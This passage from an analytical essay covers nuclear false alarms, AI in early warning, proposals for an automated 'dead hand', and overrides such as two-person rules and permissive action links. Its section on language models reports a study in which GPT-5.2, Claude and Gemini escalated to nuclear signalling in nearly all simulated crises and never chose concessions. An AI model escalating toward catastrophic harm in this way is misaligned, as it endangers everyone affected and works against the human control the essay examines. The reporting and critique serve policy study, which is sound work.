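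Seven months later, at 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD told the command that no sensor had detected a launch. The screen cleared, but then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Screens at the Pentagon also began to show an attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before officers formally ended the alert, which had lasted 32 minutes.

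Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a NORAD computer. The computer tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The error returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found more broadly that poor management had left NORAD with computers unsuited to the job.

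The officers had reached the right conclusion on 3 June, but slowly. They kept following procedures that the faulty numbers had set off, even though they could see data directly from some of the satellites and radars that showed no attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

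The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, a satellite warning centre near Moscow reported one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no second sensor to consult, because ground radars could not yet detect missiles that far away. Within minutes, he told his superiors that the alarm was false, because he distrusted the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. By his account, about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure he was right.

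Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines. Petrov stopped a false report from going up the chain of command as a real one, using a judgement about how wars start that was not part of the computer's program. The popular claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have rejected the warning themselves.

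### What an alarm proves

Petrov's reasoning has a mathematical basis. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 10 million days there would be about 10 attacks, which would set off 9.9 alarms on average, and about 1,000 false alarms:

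chance that an alarm means an attack = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) = about 1 percent

Even if a system seems extremely reliable, about 99 of every 100 attacks it reported would therefore be false alarms, because attacks are so much rarer than faults. The assumed false alarm rate is also low, given that the United States had three serious false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980.

If a second sensor that also detects 99 percent of attacks picks up nothing, as in 1979 and 1980, the chance that the first alarm is real falls to about 1 in 10,000. If the second sensor also reports an attack, and its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

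The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Nobody knows that number, but it must be higher in a severe crisis. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm means an attack 91 percent of the time. Leaders who expect a war therefore have good reason to take an alarm more seriously. But a broken chip is no less likely to cause a false alarm during a crisis, and leaders who have overestimated the danger will believe it when they should not. A machine could do this calculation instantly, but somebody would still have to tell it how likely an attack was beforehand.

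### Where AI is coming in

The Pentagon is adopting AI more slowly for nuclear command than for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), though it is making some progress with AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or into formal launch decisions.

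Participants in a February 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists, however, assumed that AI was already in parts of nuclear command and control. Some of the disagreement is about where nuclear command and control begins and what counts as AI. Software has helped process satellite and radar warnings for decades, and American intelligence analysts use machine learning to sort the satellite images that planners use to choose targets, including targets for nuclear weapons.

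Early warning is the most active area of automation. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, which was meant to reduce false tracks.

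Long expects AI to add only modestly to the risk of a false alarm from today's semi-automated system. He may be right about the rate. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer in the calculation above, an alarm would mean an attack about 9 percent of the time, up from 1 percent. But a false alarm would occur only about once in 270 years. An officer could spend a career without seeing one, and might find it very hard to believe that the first alarm was false, even though the odds would still be ten to one against an attack.

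AI could also change what the president sees. Long describes a series of small steps: the book of strike options moves to a tablet, the tablet gets links to databases, and software begins to guess what the president wants to know and finally recommends an option. Each step looks reasonable after the last, but he thinks each probably adds risk. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to people.

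Shanahan is more worried about AI outside the nuclear system. An intelligence officer might use a language model to summarise reports about Russian troop movements, and the summary might shape the assessment that reaches the president in a crisis. The president would still make the decision, but without knowing that AI had influenced it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

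## Would a state let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons?

A government could decide in peacetime to have a computer launch its nuclear weapons under specified conditions. Very few people recommend this. The arguments for it are that retaliation must be certain even if the leaders are dead, that warning times are getting shorter, and that an enemy will take a threat more seriously if no human can back out of it.

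### An American dead hand

The deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known case for an American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They reason that an enemy holds back because it expects retaliation, and that Russia or China might stop expecting it if they could kill the president and cut communications with the forces before any order went out. They propose that the president decide ahead of time how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, pick the matching answer and direct the forces. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, but the American version would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so it could launch before any landed.

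Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by the same two writers in War on the Rocks, detailed the procedure. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president whichever of these responses best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would select the response and authorise the launch itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy so. Wherever the system used AI, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree, and people would step in if they did not.

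Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen the responses. But the president would have chosen only how to respond to, say, 200 incoming missiles, and the machine would still decide whether those missiles were coming. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused a warning screen to falsely show 200 incoming missiles.

In November 1979, a simulated attack reached live warning displays and caused a false alarm. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack, since a realistic exercise supplies every signal that an attack would (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). But the radar sites had detected nothing, so an AI connected directly to them might have done better than one that read the same feed as the displays.

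The usual answer to the fear of losing the leadership is to rely on submarines. In *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that a state whose weapons can survive a first strike can tolerate losing some time, because it can always retaliate. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, suggests sending submarines out with a letter of last resort. British prime ministers already write such letters, sealed orders for a captain to open if the government appears to have been destroyed. As in the Lowther and McGiffin plan, a leader makes the decision in advance, but people carry it out, and they can wait until they are certain an attack has happened.

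The United States could not copy this without removing a different safeguard. Since 1997, its submarine crews have needed a code from outside the submarine to launch, and the Navy would have to put that code on board. O'Brien's other suggestions, including mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's plane, do not have that drawback.

Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first. Their own system would not prevent those deaths, because launching American missiles does not stop Russian ones. If deterrence failed, the system would save the land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos. It could protect people only by making an enemy less likely to attack, and submarines already provide most of that deterrence.

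The argument is stronger for a state if few of its weapons could survive a first strike. It would also become stronger for the United States if an enemy used AI and better sensors to find submarines at sea, which Lin considers possible. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* similarly says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't.

### Six minutes

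Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States in the 1950s, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

A missile flying at five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, covers some 540 kilometres in six minutes. Washington is well within that distance of the Atlantic, but the missile silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming are farther than that from any coast. A cruise missile launched offshore could therefore kill the president before he decided anything, but most of the retaliatory weapons would survive, and a successor in an airborne command post could order their use. The answers to the problem of dead leaders therefore apply here too.

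Hypersonic glide vehicles, which are launched on a large rocket and then weave through the atmosphere, could reach the silos. O'Brien points out that over a long distance they are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give a president more time. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, disagrees. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, he warns that these weapons cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes, because they get much closer before anyone detects them.

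Both could be partly right. Satellites should see the rocket as quickly as any other large missile, but ground radars detect a low-flying glide vehicle late. The president would then have an early alarm without the usual confirmation from radar. An alarm from one kind of sensor is much weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm from two. Letting a computer decide in a fraction of a second would save time, but the decision would rest on the same weak evidence.

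Lowther and McGiffin claim less than their title suggests. They wrote in 2019 that AI might ease the shortage of time "to a small degree", and that its failures are numerous. They listed three other options: mobile missiles, carried by road and rail, that an enemy could not easily destroy; a policy of striking first on good intelligence; and American missiles placed close enough to frighten rivals into negotiating. They were not mainly concerned with which of these the United States chose. Mobile missiles would deal with the shortage of time and leave a person in charge, though at great expense.

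### A threat that nobody can take back

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, as long as the other can still turn. Schelling used this image to explain how a leader might make a nuclear threat believable even though carrying it out would ruin both sides. Handing the launch decision to a computer is an extreme way for a leader to give up the ability to back down.

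Suppose NATO values the defence of one member at 10 and would lose 200 if Russia answered with a nuclear strike. NATO does better to give way if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 5 percent. If a leader who fears retaliation makes the decision, NATO might put the chance at 2 percent and fight. A computer has no such fear, so NATO gives way if it thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance that the computer is switched on and works as its makers say.

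This strategy is weak because the leader would like to announce such a machine but secretly keep a way to turn it off, so the enemy has reason to doubt the announcement. If the leader really has given up the off switch, a false alarm that a person might have ignored starts a war. If both sides adopt the strategy, neither can back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested how people threatened with a nuclear strike would react, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other a Russian AI system will launch automatically if it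 detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

The 2023 version stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The two later studies left that sentence out because a real system might include an override.

| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
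|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person read | One version | One version | Both versions, in random order |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 percent either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
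| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the 2023 study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But 42 to 47 percent of the public supported crossing Putin's line, whether a person or a machine controlled the weapons.

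The results do not fit together well. In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, which leads people to back down. But the public in 2024 found the automated threat more believable and did not clearly back down, while the members of Parliament were more likely to back down without finding it more believable. Their shift of 9 points among 117 people also amounts to only about ten politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive a retreat from such a new kind of threat. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known.

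The researchers had also expected a backlash against Russia. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, compares explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. The explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour much higher defence spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. The automated threat did not provoke a significantly stronger reaction than the ordinary nuclear one, perhaps because feelings about Russia were already so strong. A leader who has decided to make a nuclear threat would therefore lose little more in foreign opinion by automating it.

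The scenario is easier for Putin than real life because intelligence agencies confirm that the machine exists, whereas his real enemies would have to guess. The studies also measure only the effect on the people he threatens, not whether he would accept the risk of a computer mistaking a NATO exercise for an attack. Still, they identify a motive that most of the debate overlooks. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that Perimeter was defensive, meant to guarantee retaliation, while an automated threat could help a state keep territory it had just invaded.

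### Would leaders give up the decision?

Singer thinks no government will ever let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians usually trust their own judgement, he argues, and none would give up the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, public outcry would end the career of anyone who tried. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing, since they dislike handing important decisions to anyone. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has sole authority to order a launch.

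Perimeter complicates this argument because it took no power away from a Soviet leader who was alive and could still communicate. A leader who guards his power jealously may even prefer such a machine to giving generals advance permission to launch and trusting them not to use it too early. Soviet leaders apparently lacked that trust.

North Korea passed a law in 2022 that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would follow standing orders, as it did in the American instructions code-named Furtherance. But the law shows that an autocrat can find it useful to tell his enemies that killing him will not stop a launch.

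Public outcry could not stop Perimeter or Furtherance, because both governments kept their plans secret. Singer's argument holds up better for the final decision to launch, since Soviet leaders apparently chose to keep a crew in the bunker even though they feared an attack that would kill the entire leadership.

Singer argues that AI's speed in finding targets matters less for nuclear weapons. Armies want AI to find mobile missile launchers, he writes, but nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen beforehand. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The military might never publish a request for such a sensitive project, but Singer's general point about targets is sound.

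It doesn't apply to Perimeter, though, because the Soviet Union did not build that system to find targets faster. If anything, Perimeter reduced the need for speed. As Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge, it gave Soviet leaders a chance to ride out a first strike and still retaliate. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The American system they propose, by contrast, would launch on the warning itself when in automatic mode.

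Singer objects on technical grounds that an enemy could feed an AI false data, and that nobody can train one on past nuclear wars because there have been none. Horowitz made the second point to Field in 2019, saying that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks. Perimeter needed no training data because its designers gave it a short list of conditions to check. Engineers also have plenty of launch data from missile tests, space rockets and conventional wars, so software can learn what a launch looks like.

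The machine cannot learn from those data whether a particular launch is the start of a nuclear war. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack, and he could not have learned that from records of past attacks. The objection is therefore much stronger against a machine that judges incoming missiles than against one that waits for nuclear explosions.

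A living leader with time to decide is very unlikely to hand the launch decision to a computer. A system that launches only if the leadership disappears is a more plausible danger. A frightened government could build one, keep it secret and regard it as a precaution. Such a system would appeal most to a regime that has few submarines and does not trust its generals.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

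In February 2026 newspapers reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The figure came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

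On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The models picked from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game revealed their actions only after both had chosen. Occasionally it replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only that model it was a mistake.

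Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of the games, or 20 out of 21. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne as giving the same figure for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

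No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

These results don't show whether a state would delegate a launch, because Payne put the models in charge at the start. They are also weak evidence of what the models would do with real weapons, because the models were playing a contest for territory in which nobody died, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No humans played the same roles for comparison. An official who believed the results would have one more reason to keep these models away from a launch decision. A dead hand system is meant to follow a rule set in advance, so it would not be a language model bargaining with an enemy.

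"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is more concerned that militaries already use such models to advise people.

### What governments have promised

Several nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to human control, but their wording differs. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as Lin quotes it, commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France has endorsed nearly the same words. Britain promises to keep "human political control" at all times. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

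The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in late 2025, with the United States and Russia voting against it. The American vote is weak evidence of American intentions, because the United States had already promised in the posture review to do much of what the resolution called for.

| Commitment | What should stay under human control | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
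| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing the president's decision and carrying it out | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear decisions | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty, which Congress can change |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement, with no treaty or inspections |
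| British and French policy | Political control (Britain); informing and carrying out the decision (France) | National policy, which either government can change |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI | A recommendation, which binds nobody |

Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. It is also the only country known to have built something like a dead hand.

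A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, Donald Trump had not withdrawn the understanding with Xi. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. Singer is less impressed, and thinks it came easily because neither leader would ever have considered the alternative. If he is right, the statement has not yet stopped either country from doing anything it wanted to do. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further than section 1638 by forbidding the use of AI to decide on a launch.

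Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would break both the American policy and the understanding with China. An American copy of Perimeter might not, because people in a bunker would make the final decision. A government could therefore say it had kept human control, even though those people would be acting on a machine's assessment that the country was under attack and that they were now in charge.

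### Deciding and advising

Lin describes a similar gap at the top of the chain. Software could process the satellite and radar data, identify an apparent attack and give the president a confident recommendation, with no person involved before then. The president would still decide, so there would be a human in the loop. But his only information about the attack would come from the software, and automation bias would make him more likely to accept its recommendation.

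The understanding between Biden and Xi would allow this arrangement, because it covers only the decision. The posture review is stricter, since the word "informing" should require a person to take part in assessing the warning. But the review does not specify how much that person has to know or do, so an officer who forwards the software's conclusion after ten seconds might count as taking part. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues more broadly that the principle of a human in the loop has no agreed definition and nobody to enforce it.

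Singer does not expect leaders to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems right, but the advice can shape their judgement before they have formed it. Even the manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would show the president a single option, labelled as the choice he made himself when he was calm. He could reject it, but he would have to decide within minutes that his earlier choice was wrong or that the computer's assessment of the attack was wrong.

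Payne's games are more useful as evidence about advisers than about delegation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it typically escalated beyond threatening an all-out strike, and it won 75 percent of them. The deadlines came with different stories, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. But someone who tested such a model only on slow-moving crises might conclude that it gives cautious advice, without learning how it would advise a president with seven minutes to answer a missile warning.

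## Multiple overrides: how they work and whether they would last

Bad advice from a machine can lead to a nuclear launch only if no person or device catches the mistake in time. An override is a point at which a person or an independent device can block, stop or reverse a system's action. Nuclear forces already have several overrides, and arms control specialists want more before AI spreads further into warning and planning. The protection they provide depends more on whether a single fault can defeat them all than on how many there are.

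### The overrides in use

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each can watch the other. Missile warning uses both satellites and radars. The sunlit clouds that caused a false alarm in Soviet satellites in 1983 would not have caused one in a radar.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops it from arming without the right code. Warheads also carry sensors that prevent a detonation unless they detect the spin, changes of altitude and other physical effects of a real attack, as the political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A thief could presumably fake the signals these sensors detect, because they come from outside the weapon's tamper-resistant shell, according to the computer scientist Steven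 Bellovin (2004) in *The secret code is 00000000*. The coded lock sits inside the shell, and a weapons designer quoted in a set of slides by Bellovin (2004) compared bypassing the lock to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

These locks mainly protect weapons in storage and transit. Technicians unlock the warheads for silo and submarine missiles before fitting them, according to War on the Rocks. A separate lock on the launch equipment then protects the missile, and crews open that lock with a code included in the launch order.

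The president can also rescind a launch order (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), but has only a few minutes to do so for land-based missiles. A bomber can turn around hours after take-off. Missile crews have also had to improvise. Blair (2015), the former launch officer, says that when equipment wrongly indicated during the Cold War that a missile was about to launch itself, an Air Force security team parked a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

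| Override | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One officer acting without orders | A false order that both officers believe |
| Two kinds of sensor | A fault in one of them | A fault in the software that merges their data |
| Permissive action link | A thief, or a unit without the code | Anyone who has the code |
| Abort command | An order the president regrets in time | A missile already in flight |
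| Barrier between AI and the launch order | Software that sends or alters an order by itself | A wrong conclusion that a person passes on |

None of these would stop a president who believes a false alarm, has the right codes and does not change his mind.

### Keeping AI out of the launch order

The barrier in the last row is still mostly a proposal. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by Arms Control Association head Daryl Kimball (2026), calls for "firebreaks" in command systems. He wants AI that helps with early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. He also wants governments to keep AI out of choosing targets, both in nuclear war plans and during a war.

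With a physical gap, a person has to read the warning on one system and act on another, so a program could not cross the gap by itself, however badly it malfunctioned. But the gap may be hard to keep. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission. Kimball also warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, so a configuration error in software meant for conventional operations could reach nuclear weapons.

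The Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring a new review, tests and authorisation before an agency can move a tool bought for maintenance or for sorting satellite images into a more sensitive job. This is meant to keep a president's book of strike options from gradually turning into a program that recommends one. The group also wants testers to evaluate the people and the AI together, since a model that does well alone may still mislead a tired officer.

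The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Five offices, including Strategic Command and the agency that looks after the warheads, would write the standards together. The Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the modernisation of the arsenal.

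The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* supports using AI for reliable communications but advises against any automated retaliatory launch. It favours a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is proven. It also favours publishing research on fail-safe designs so that rivals can use them too.

Much of this is still general. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's outline of a project with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley, calls the recommendations so far "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draw up specific measures, try them in exercises set in the United States, and then ask specialists on other nuclear states whether the measures would work there.

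Governments also disagree about where a barrier should go. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states have pledged human control without defining which actions it covers. China uses the term "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure. According to Kimball, Russia, which had made no clear pledge, reported in May 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. That wording would allow almost any arrangement of people and machines.

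### Three checks and one shared fault

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think governments should promise a result instead of a particular safeguard. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. The idea comes from nuclear power, where in 1986 the American regulator set a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation and left designers some freedom in how to achieve it.

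To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong, list the checks that might catch it, and multiply the chances that each check fails. Suppose a warning program reports an attack that is not happening. A second kind of sensor, an officer who examines the raw data and another command centre can each reject the report. If all three accept it, assume that the president, with no time to ask questions, orders a launch. If each check wrongly accepts a false report 1 time in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated:

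chance that all three fail = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

If one such false report occurs every ten years, the risk of an accidental launch is 1 in 10 million a year, which equals the suggested ceiling.

But the mistakes may well be related. A common-cause failure is one fault or false input that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. In November 1979, for example, the same simulated attack appeared on screens at several command centres. Suppose a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats all three:

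chance that all three fail = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) = about 1 in 1,000

The system is now a thousand times more dangerous, even though each check is as reliable as before. A fourth check with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because the shared cause already accounts for nearly all the risk. Cutting the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,000. A military that can make only one improvement should usually make its existing checks less alike rather than add another.

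AI could introduce a shared cause of failure where there was none. If a program merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them separately, one fault in that program can spoil both sets of data and mislead every officer who relies on its output. Su and colleagues point out that corrupted training data can also skew a model's conclusions without anyone noticing. The several algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's proposed dead hand would offer less protection if they had all learned from the same simulated attacks. A separate screen showing unprocessed radar data would be a simple precaution, as long as someone has the training and time to read it.

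People too can make the same mistake at the same time. In a severe crisis, the officer, the other command centre and the president may all expect an attack, which would make each of them more likely to believe a false report.

These calculations are useful for comparing designs, but they cannot prove that a system is safe. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly. Shanahan, the retired general, writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American command system in a real crisis. A long record without an accidental launch would not prove safety either. Even if the chance of one were 1 in 27 a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. Saltini and Pan say that promises to keep a human in the loop give only an illusion of safety unless states also stay below a numerical ceiling,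 but a ceiling that nobody can check could create the same illusion.

### Always and never

Checks can also stop a launch that a president wants, because a radio fails, a code arrives garbled, or an officer hesitates. If each of the three checks independently has a 5 percent chance of blocking a valid order, and all three must approve, the chance of a block is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 14 percent. The table compares this with a rule that requires any two of the three approvals.

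| Rule | False launch gets through, if failures are unrelated | False launch gets through, if a tenth of failures are shared | Valid order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 5 percent |
| All three must approve | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14 percent |
| Any two must approve | 3 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 0.7 percent |

A general looking at the last column would worry that one retaliation in seven might not happen, and that an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, or they will not deter anyone, and must never go off otherwise. A measure that helps meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Feaver calls this conflict the always/never dilemma. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that American commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reproduced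 in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

Armed forces therefore have a legitimate reason to resist extra checks. If failures are unrelated, requiring all three approvals instead of any two makes a false launch about 300 times less likely. If a tenth of failures are shared, that benefit almost disappears, but requiring the third approval still makes a valid order about 20 times more likely to fail. Officers who object to another veto may be right, unless it relies on information that the other approvers do not have.

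The launch rule for American land-based missiles favors "always", since any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles. With the same error rates as in the table, that rule would block a valid order only about 3 times in 100,000, but let a false one through about once in 1,000. The real danger is harder to estimate because all five crews act on the same kind of coded message, so a false order with valid codes could deceive every crew.

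More time eases the conflict. If all three checks must approve but a commander can resend a blocked order, the chance that it fails twice is about 2 percent, and three times about 0.3 percent. This assumes that the cause is temporary, such as a garbled message, and not a destroyed antenna. A president trying to launch before enemy warheads land has no time for repeated attempts, but one who plans to retaliate later from submarines may have hours.

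Feaver therefore thinks the best reforms would give the president and advisers more time, such as better communications and perhaps missile defences. Kimball would go further and have states give up plans for prompt nuclear counterattack. That would remove much of the military reason for skipping checks, but opponents would see it as weakening deterrence.

### Kennedy's locks

The permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons, is the best historical test of whether overrides last. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for use by American forces.

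Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo on the options eight days earlier. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a psychotic individual, help meet the requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, and keep a stolen weapon from working. He thought the available equipment would deal well with a psychotic individual and deter unauthorised use by troops. To defeat a determined thief, engineers would need to develop weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tampered with the lock.

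Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened with a number. For some bombs that could not easily take one, technicians would put a combination lock over the socket for the plug that armed the weapon. Troops would keep these plugs, and those for shells and short-range missiles, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that it had little room for a lock. He expected the programme Kennedy chose to take until August 1964.

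Some people immediately raised the "always" side of the dilemma, fearing that equipment built in a hurry would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the devices were simple, but conceded that a weapon would not work if its number never arrived from headquarters. Officials also changed the device's name to make the idea easier for the military to accept. According to Bellovin's slides, it was originally called a "Prohibited Action Link".

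The lock was difficult for a thief to remove, but the government could waive it without anyone touching the hardware. Wiesner wrote that, if circumstances demanded it, headquarters could send the number to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the old state of readiness.

Bellovin argues that the locks were mainly a way to control weapons in the hands of allies. Congress worried about how stable those allies were, and the Soviet Union feared German access to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon wanted the locks for a different reason. It planned to place small nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where the enemy might capture them in the first days of a war or a desperate junior officer might use them without permission. The locks made this safer, so in this case an override gave the military more freedom in where to station its weapons.

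### The eight zeros

Missiles in American silos were a different case, because there were no allies to control and an enemy army was unlikely to capture them. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, its new land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

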